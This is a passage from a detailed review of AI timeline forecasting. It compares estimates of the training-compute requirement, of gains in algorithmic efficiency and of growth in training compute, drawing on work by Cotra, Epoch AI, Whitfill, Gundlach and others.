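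Epoch AI nevertheless relied on the polls in its forecasting model, and called the slowdown factor perhaps the model's most subjective parameter. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for AI, was still describing the experiment as a possibility in May 2024. It had tried different values for the two polled inputs, none of which seemed wildly implausible, and some of them moved the median date decades later. Epoch AI had meanwhile given extra scrutiny to the scaling law, the input that already had data behind it. It tried to replicate DeepMind's fit and found inconsistencies in the published data.

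### What forecasters could be asked

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's assumptions.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
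|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time from better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Training-compute requirement | The weighted anchors | No question |

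With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a 20% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2050 instead of 46%, and its median moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Most of the change came from slower growth in spending and, to a lesser extent, a slower fall in compute prices. Hadshar made the same comparison for the Direct Approach, again without forecasts of the compute requirement, and the median moved from 2036 to 2065.

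The superforecasters were already wrong about spending when the tournament closed, if Epoch AI is right that GPT-4's training had cost about $50 million that August. Their forecast of algorithmic progress was closer than Cotra's to the halving time of about nine months that Epoch AI later estimated.

The empty cell in the table has a simple explanation. A tournament question needs an answer that somebody can check by a certain date. Organisers can look up the price of a chip in 2024, but nobody can look up how much compute a transformative model would have needed with 2020 algorithms. The omission shows in the results. Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, but when the institute asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. They must have disagreed with something that the questions did not cover, such as the requirement or the whole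 idea of forecasting from compute. (The institute's threshold for transformative AI, 15% growth in world output in a year, was lower than Cotra's.)

So research did go mainly to the inputs people could measure, but that effort was not necessarily misplaced, because those inputs also mattered a great deal. Replacing them moved Cotra's median by 40 years with the compute requirement unchanged. Hadshar added that Cotra's model is very sensitive to the compute requirement, and that if the requirement is low enough, even the superforecasters' slow growth rates are consistent with very short timelines. Which parameter matters most therefore depends on the values a forecaster starts with.

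### Inferring the requirement or replacing it

Systems that have already been trained provide some evidence about the compute requirement. Cotra ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and discounted values up to 10²⁷, because companies could have afforded such runs and would have profited from them. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. Barnett and Besiroglu made a similar correction with a statistical model in which the chance of transformative AI rises with the size of the largest training run. John Crox later inferred a requirement in the 2025 update of Davidson's model.

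If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it is about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026. That is past the median of the lifetime anchor, and the economy is not growing ten times as fast. But Cotra gave that anchor only 5% of the weight, and the short-horizon median is still two orders of magnitude higher, so the evidence so far counts mainly against the low end of the distribution.

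In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that the choice of anchors had hardly mattered. The high and low anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. He acknowledged that this might have been luck. The cancellation also concerns the middle of the distribution, whereas Open Philanthropy cared most about early dates, which got much of their probability from the low anchors. Faster growth supports Alexander's argument, though, because at 10.7-fold a year, the thirteen orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchors take under 13 years to cross instead of 23.

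Alexander also used METR's results to judge the horizons, and considered the seconds anchor ruled out because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were close to doing those that take a day. This conflates the length of task that a finished system can complete, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a system must act in training before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. Cotra expected some skills learned over short horizons to carry over to longer tasks. If they have, AI systems that complete long tasks are as compatible with the short-horizon anchor as with the others.

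The AI Futures Project's model forecasts METR's measure, the length of task that AI can complete. Its forecasters extrapolate this length to the threshold at which AI would begin seriously improving itself, which Alexander reports they guess is between a few weeks and a few months. That range spans roughly one order of magnitude rather than thirteen, and researchers can check the trend whenever a developer releases a model. However, the uncertainty has partly shifted to whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, which can change the model's forecast date by two decades.

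Research since 2020 has not narrowed estimates of the training-compute requirement in a way that would persuade someone who doubted the biological anchors. Carlsmith gave a better-supported central estimate of the brain's compute. The Direct Approach reached a similar central requirement by a different method, but it relied on guessed inputs, so the agreement is weak evidence. The requirement does have rough bounds. The lower bound rises with each larger training run, and Cotra gave a 90% chance that evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most criticisms of the method but defends it as a way to set such bounds. For more precise dates, some leading forecasters now extrapolate the length of tasks AI can complete instead of using this parameter.

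## Gains in algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency directly, unlike the training-compute requirement. They choose a level of performance, work out how much compute each year's algorithms need to reach it, and report how long that amount takes to halve. In 2020 Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three years but acknowledged having spent little time on the question. Later estimates range from about two months to a year and a half, and researchers now also disagree about what the halving time measures.

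### A measurement from six image classifiers

The main evidence in 2020 came from OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown trained open-source copies of popular image classifiers until each one matched AlexNet, the 2012 system that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Each classifier had to include the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test photographs. They then calculated the total calculations used in training by multiplying the calculations per photograph by the number of photographs each classifier had to see.

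Five later systems each set a new record for efficiency. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, the next three needed 11, 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, needed 44 times less. That reduction over seven years gives the 16-month halving time that Cotra started from.

Small choices affected the estimates because they rested on so few systems. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule on which the training steps shrink, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold, and the compute needed would have halved about every 17 months. The choice of task had a larger effect. In machine translation, a 2017 system matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved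 about every six months.

Hernandez and Brown wrote that there was "massive disagreement" about how much progress to expect in the near and long term, and they hoped that measurements would ground the discussion in evidence.

### Separating algorithms from compute

The halving time also depends on the level of performance a researcher picks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for classifiers that get 60% of the photographs right on the first guess, and 0.7 months for those that get 88% right. An old classifier can reach an easy target, such as AlexNet's level, with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. It may never reach a hard target, however much compute it gets, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from algorithms.

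Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single equation to 124 vision models, using each model's accuracy, training compute, dataset size and year. They estimated a mean halving time of 8.95 months for the compute needed to reach a given accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and the fast end of Cotra's range.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to text. They started from the same DeepMind scaling law as the Direct Approach, and let both the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D become more effective with time. Slightly rearranged, and without the constant for unpredictable text, their equation for the loss L is:

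**L = A / (N × e^(pY))^a + B / (D × e^(qY))^b**

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly rates at which better algorithms get more out of each parameter and each token. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, N × D, so better algorithms increase effective compute at the rate p + q. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance therefore halves about every 0.69/(p + q) years.

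The data term shows how the fit separates the effect of better algorithms from the effect of scale. Comparing models from the same year that trained on different amounts of data gives b, the effect of extra data. Comparing models from different years that trained on the same amount gives b × q, the effect of a year of progress. Dividing b × q by b leaves q. If b is 0.1 and the data term falls by 10% a year among models trained on equal amounts of data, then q is about 1.05, and each token is as useful as 2.9 tokens were a year earlier. Real models rarely match exactly in year or amount of data, so a regression makes all the comparisons at once.

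Ho and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their preferred equation gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, and pooling the ten that predicted best gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. When they left out transformers, the halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval was wide enough to include algorithms getting worse.

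At this rate, algorithms would have improved efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold estimate because their data did not directly show a gain of that size. They also warned that some improvements help only large models, and that developers had tended to adopt better algorithms and bigger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not later stages such as fine-tuning.

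Neither paper's introduction mentions timeline models. Erdil and Besiroglu began with a debate about how much recent progress came from scale and how much from better algorithms, and their summary for Epoch's website, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, presents the work as a return to Hernandez and Brown's question. Ho and colleagues asked the same question about language models, and cited Davidson's takeoff model only in a footnote, as another use of effective compute. The researchers' personal links to timeline modelling were stronger, since most of them worked at Epoch, which had set out to supply forecasting models with numbers like these. Hobbhahn, who had argued that Cotra's rate was too slow, commented on both papers, and Davidson commented on the one about language models. Timeline models probably helped interest Epoch in the question, but the debate about scale would have been reason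 enough to study it.

### The selection-bias argument

The equation implies that all developers have the same algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this is hard to believe, since it would mean that universities had algorithms as good as Anthropic's in 2025. Differences between developers that the data do not record would average out and do little harm to the estimates if they were unrelated to the size of the training run. But developers decide how much to train after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments, so better algorithms probably go with larger training runs.

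If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the gains from those algorithms to model size. The estimate of b is then too high, and dividing by it makes algorithmic progress look too slow. If developers with better algorithms use less data, b comes out too low and progress looks too fast. Whitfill thought either could be true. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company that can lead the market with a modest training run has little reason to pay for a huge one.

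Whitfill's evidence on the direction of the bias comes from experiments that kept the algorithms fixed and varied only the size. These experiments have no selection problem, and they put b at about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. If the regression's estimate is nine times too low, it makes progress look nine times too fast. The true halving time would then be about six years instead of eight months, and even Cotra's assumption would be too optimistic.

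Whitfill called this a first pass, since the two values could differ for many reasons. One reason is that they measure different declines. The experimental value describes how fast the loss falls toward the floor set by unpredictable text. Ho and colleagues generally left the floor out, so their exponent describes the fall in total loss, which is proportionally smaller. Leaving out the floor shrinks b and the yearly effect b × q by about the same factor, so q should barely change. Ho and colleagues found that including the floor made no practical difference to the halving time. Some of the ninefold gap, though probably not all of it, therefore has little effect on q.

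Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates and assuming a true gain of 45% a year. The regression estimated a gain of 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume. Later evidence suggests they differ a lot. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), improvements shared across the industry raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied, while the compute developers needed to reach the same capability differed by up to 61-fold.

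Anson Ho replied in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calling the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thought that efficiency was improving several-fold a year, partly because different methods had given similar answers. Whitfill and two co-authors, for example, had themselves estimated a threefold gain a year, with an interval of twofold to 40-fold. But these methods all rely on records of models that developers chose to train, so the same bias could affect all of them. Ho also made a more direct comparison between two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

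Newer estimates of this type show faster gains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, on which a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. This let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Their main method gave a sixfold gain a year, and two alternatives gave tenfold and 20-fold. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls in later models. He found a 16-fold or 60-fold gain a year, depending on how he combined the trends, and his overall estimate is about 20-fold.

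A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Scher's post objected that some models in the data, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model would look like a huge improvement on them. The commenter expected that excluding these models would give results close to earlier estimates. This is Whitfill's second case, in which worse algorithms go with bigger training runs and progress looks faster than it is.

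### Gains that grow with scale

Whitfill recommended experiments as a way around the bias. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing one innovation at a time. They used ablations, changing one part of a model back to an older design and measuring how much more compute it then needs. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the move to transformers from LSTMs (the older type of network that dominated language modelling), gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the innovations partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total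 to about 76-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gave a factor of 352. The only other innovation whose value grew with scale was DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, usually called Chinchilla scaling, which contributed a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

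The halving time can therefore reflect larger training runs as well as new algorithms. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, their advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing, and a researcher using the regression would have measured years of steady algorithmic progress. Steven Byrnes, who gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), concluded that the eight-month figure was mostly an artifact of the method. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured growth rate depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

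If most of the measured gain depends on scale, forecasters cannot add algorithmic progress to growth in compute as a separate source of growth, because slower growth in compute would also slow the measured gains in efficiency.

The experiments were too small to fully support this conclusion. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budgets. Small errors in the slope become large when extrapolated that far. The paper now explains a 3,360-fold gain, down from 6,930-fold in an earlier version. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the earlier total, and puts the part of the gain that does not depend on scale at about 9% a year, far below the other measures it lists. The revised total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, untested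 innovations or a somewhat different slope for the LSTM.

Open Philanthropy paid for this work, and Gundlach and colleagues wrote that their results call for corrections to forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains at any level of compute. They named the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario and a model of AI automation by Erdil and others. None of the earlier papers was aimed so explicitly at forecasts, although Gundlach and colleagues' stated reason for starting was to understand where progress comes from, rather than how sensitive any model is.

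### Better data or better models

A halving time can reflect more than better algorithms. Byrnes, who disclaimed any expertise in training language models, compared three figures that seemed to agree: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months; a fourfold yearly gain suggested by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; and the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress* (2025), which concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Byrnes suspected that Amodei was including the engineering that keeps ever larger clusters of chips in use. Forecasters already count that as growth in compute, so adding Amodei's figure would count it twice.

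Byrnes guessed that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, improvements to the core learning method had raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. The rest of what people call algorithmic progress included better data, ways of handling longer texts, and optimisations for particular hardware, which can bring no further gains once a chip is fully used. It also included changes such as training models to reason, which Byrnes thought mattered mainly for the new abilities they create.

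As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months. That is close to the eight-month figure, but Byrnes could explain the 600-fold drop with a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, so they show only that the small estimate for algorithms is possible.

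Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the split between data and models directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took the best-known open model recipe and a representative public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, much less than the 44 that multiplying the two separate factors would give. The ablations of Gundlach and colleagues also showed that separate gains do not simply multiply.

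Patel and Han expected their result to understate progress at the frontier, because many model improvements are meant to make huge training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. The result could, however, overstate gains from better data, since a small model has little capacity and may benefit more from careful data selection than a large one. Their choice of easy benchmarks also favours some kinds of data over others.

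The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives another controlled measurement. Since 2024, entrants have raced to train a small model on fixed data to a fixed loss, and each record comes with a full account of the method. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach combined these records with earlier replications of GPT-2 and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2-fold with improvements in data and its use. Unlike in the LSTM experiments, the gains showed little sign of growing with scale and were slightly larger for small models. But entrants optimise for one size of model, and the competition's founder has said that some of their tricks are unlikely to work on bigger ones.

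Two studies from late 2026 suggest that the transformer and Chinchilla scaling are not the only advances whose benefits depend on scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 64 training runs with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. These runs revealed differences between designs that small academic runs almost entirely hide, and one addition to the transformer saved about 30% of training tokens in the largest models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports design changes whose savings increase with compute, contrary to the common belief that such changes save the same proportion at every size.

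Developers already run experiments of this type because they need the results for their own work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each proposed change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. The developer fits a scaling law to the old recipe, calculates how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new recipe's loss, and divides that by the compute the new recipe used. The developer accepts a change only if it reliably saves compute as the models get larger. This is close to the experiment that Whitfill wanted. Forecasters would learn more from a few years of such results than from another regression on public models, but companies would need to publish them.

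### Whether the uncertainty shrank

The table converts the main estimates to halving times. Where a study reported yearly gains, the months are a conversion.

| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Six image classifiers | 1.7× | 16 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | 124 vision models | 2.5× | 9.0 | 3.6–25 |
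| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models | 2.7× | 8.4 | 4.5–14 |
| Ho's recalculation, 2026 | The 2024 study with updated data | 3× | 7.6 | 2–21 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 4.6 | 2–12 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Later models matching earlier ones | 20× | 2.8 | 1.6–12 (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 11 | None given |
| Gundlach, 2026 | Speedrun records, fixed data | 1.6× | 18 | None given |
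| Patel and Han, 2026 | Recipes and datasets from seven years | 1.6× | 18 | 17–21 (one standard deviation) |

The published interval shrank between 2022 and 2024. Its upper end was seven times its lower end in Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of vision models, and about three times in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models. The two studies covered different kinds of AI, so the second did not strictly narrow the first. The 2024 interval also reflected only the uncertainty within one chosen equation. The interval was much wider when Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best equations, and in the 2026 recalculation the upper end is about ten times the lower. Ho's personal estimate, which includes training after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Nobody had published an interval for this parameter in 2020, so there is no starting width to compare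 with, but a realistic range in 2026 is no narrower than the one Erdil and Besiroglu gave in 2022.

Central estimates of algorithmic progress have not converged. Estimates from observational studies have risen, while controlled experiments on small models find gains of about 1.6-fold a year, close to the rate that Hernandez and Brown measured in 2020 by a similar method. Both may be roughly right, because they measure different things. Retraining small models to reach an easy target leaves out gains that appear only at scale, while comparing models that companies have released includes the effects of better data, later stages of training and any selection bias.

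For timeline models, the relevant gain is the one since 2020 at the scale of the largest training runs, because Cotra stated the compute requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. Most of the 22,000-fold improvement over LSTMs therefore does not count. Gundlach calculated that the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* predict only a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, or about 1.3-fold a year, the same as Cotra's adjusted rate. That figure leaves out data and post-training, and the speedrun records for the same years imply a 6.8-fold gain. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models alone gave a one-time gain of about tenfold on some benchmarks. Cotra's rate was therefore probably too slow for AI progress as a whole, but the threefold rate that Astral Codex Ten used to correct it is much less certain than its use in the forecasts suggests.

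People outside the field now have to choose among these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a single 2024 study for algorithmic efficiency. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers whether governments could restrain AI by limiting compute, gives a range of threefold to 60-fold a year. The results of every controlled experiment in the table are below that range.

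## Growth in training compute

Effective compute has two factors, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, and physical compute is much easier to measure. For a well-documented model, a researcher can count the calculations, as Hernandez and Brown did for image classifiers in 2020. If the developer discloses only the hardware, the researcher can multiply the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the fraction of the chips' capacity used. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, introduced two such methods in *AI and Compute* in 2018 and applied them to 15 systems. They found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or nearly twelvefold growth a year.

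### From 15 systems to thousands

Other researchers soon found very different rates. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled after *AI and Compute* came out, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) recorded the training compute of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, about three times as many as earlier collections. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date, so the slope of each line gives a doubling time.

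Training compute doubled every 21 months until about 2010, roughly in step with Moore's Law, and every 5.7 months after that. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to 16 very large models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months. They picked these models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and warned that they were not confident in the distinction.

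The distinction mattered for forecasting because timeline models depend on how fast the largest runs grow. Doubling every 5.7 months means 4.3-fold growth a year, compared with 2.3-fold for doubling every 9.9 months. The slower rate soon turned out to be too low. Extrapolating it from GPT-3 gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times as much.

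In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It now defined frontier models as those whose training compute ranked in the top ten when they were released, which removed the need to sort models by eye. For recent years it recommended a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, which it checked against the two largest models whose compute it had estimated. Growth at that rate from GPT-3 onward predicts 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4–8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the estimates for both models fall within those ranges.

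| Estimate | Models | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | 15 systems, 2012–2018 | 11.6× | – | 3.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 2.5–6.9× | 5.7 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large-scale, 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 1.6–2.9× | 9.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models since 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 5.9 |
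| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier models since 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 5.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× | 5.2 |

The last row shows Epoch AI's current headline figure. Epoch AI's database held more than 3,700 models by November 2026, according to its *AI scaling*.

The 2022 interval for the largest models does not overlap any of the later ones, mainly because the definition of a frontier model changed. The choice of data also affects the result. Including AlphaGo Zero and a related Go program in the 2024 analysis lowers recent frontier growth from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier ones. A forecaster in mid-2020 could have defended any rate between those two, which differ by about 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. The 2026 interval of four- to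 sixfold spans 0.18 orders of magnitude, so the uncertainty about past growth has fallen by roughly half.

Sevilla and colleagues hoped that their work would "improve our forecasts for the development of advanced ML systems", and by then Open Philanthropy was funding Sevilla. But they don't name a timeline model as their reason for the work, and the three conflicting growth rates already published were reason enough to do it.

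### Spending, price and length of run

A single growth rate is not enough to forecast training compute decades ahead, because the components of that growth have different limits. The size of the economy limits spending, chip technology limits how far the price of a FLOP can fall, and developers will wait only so long for a training run to finish.

| Component | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
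| Spending per run, amortised | 2.4× (2.0–3.1×) | Since 2016 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3–1.4× | Recent trend |
| Number of chips per run | 1.7× (1.5–1.9×) | Since 2018 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.4× (1.4–1.5×) | Since 2018 |
| Length of run | 1.5× (1.4–1.7×) | Since 2018 |

The spending estimate comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which counts hardware, energy and staff. It amortises the hardware, including only the cost of the part of the chips' working life that a run uses. At 2.4-fold growth a year, spending doubles every nine and a half months, whereas Cotra had assumed a doubling time of two years or more.

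Cotra's assumption that compute prices would halve every two and a half years held up much better. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, and in 2026 that it had historically grown by about 30% a year, which means doubling every 2.6 years. The prices developers pay can still rise temporarily. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for running models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

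The last three rows of the table come from Epoch AI's breakdown of frontier runs into the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The three growth rates multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, which is below the 4.2-fold growth in total compute only because many models lack one of the three numbers. For models with all three, the product grows 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves, may add a little, but only 22 models had an estimate.

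The table gives two alternative ways to account for the same growth, and mixing them would count the length of the training run twice. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much in amortised terms, so spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar already includes the length of the run. Together, these two factors give about 3.1- to 3.4-fold growth, which is somewhat low but compatible with the measured rate, given the wide interval for spending.

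The length of training runs cannot keep growing for much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that it has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and argues that runs much longer than a year are unlikely. At that rate, a run of 100 days, the reported length of GPT-4's, would grow to a full year in under four years. Total training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, but would have grown about 3.4-fold a year without longer runs. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can maintain the faster rate only by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

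### What could stop the trend

The faster training compute grows, the sooner it reaches a limit. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extrapolated OpenAI's estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. They concluded that costs, chip supply and engineering problems made this growth unsustainable, and suggested that it might already have begun to slow. If compute grows four- or fivefold a year instead, it will take about 1.6 times as long to reach the same limits.

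Once Epoch AI had a growth rate for training compute that it trusted, it studied what could limit that growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows why those limits were worth studying. If existing trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts (GW), about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) projects that, if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. It then estimates the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

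| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chips and their supporting equipment needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to halve energy use again, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, the power needed would rise about 200-fold, to about 6 gigawatts.

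Whether one developer could get 6 GW depends on several guesses. Epoch AI expected US data centres to grow from 40 to 90 GW, with uses other than AI taking 60 GW of the total. It assumed that the leading company would hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run. That gives 8 GW, which is enough for the trend to continue, but with little margin. Building power stations would be affordable, at roughly 40% of the cost of the chips. Expanding the grid would be slower, since new transmission lines take about ten years and new plants in the United States wait around five years for a connection.

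Chips looked less restrictive. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents (chips counted by their speed relative to an H100). The bottlenecks in production were packaging, which joins processors to memory, and making the fast memory. Epoch AI projected chip output would grow 30% to 100% a year, which in the median case would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Latency limits training compute in a way that more spending cannot easily fix. A model trains on one batch of examples at a time, and each batch has to pass through all the layers of the network and back before the next can start. Developers can use more chips by making the batches larger, but beyond some size, adding more examples to a batch improves training little. A larger model needs more batches in sequence, and only so many fit into a few months. This limit is at least ten times higher than the trend in training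 compute.

Epoch AI concluded that the 2030 training run was likely feasible and that power was the first limit it would reach. However, its range for power across many sites is compatible with training compute growing anywhere from 2.7-fold to 5.8-fold a year for six years from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023. That spread is wider than Epoch AI's interval for past growth. Epoch AI also did not assess whether anyone would pay for the run, which it said would take hundreds of billions of dollars.

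### The forecasts against the record

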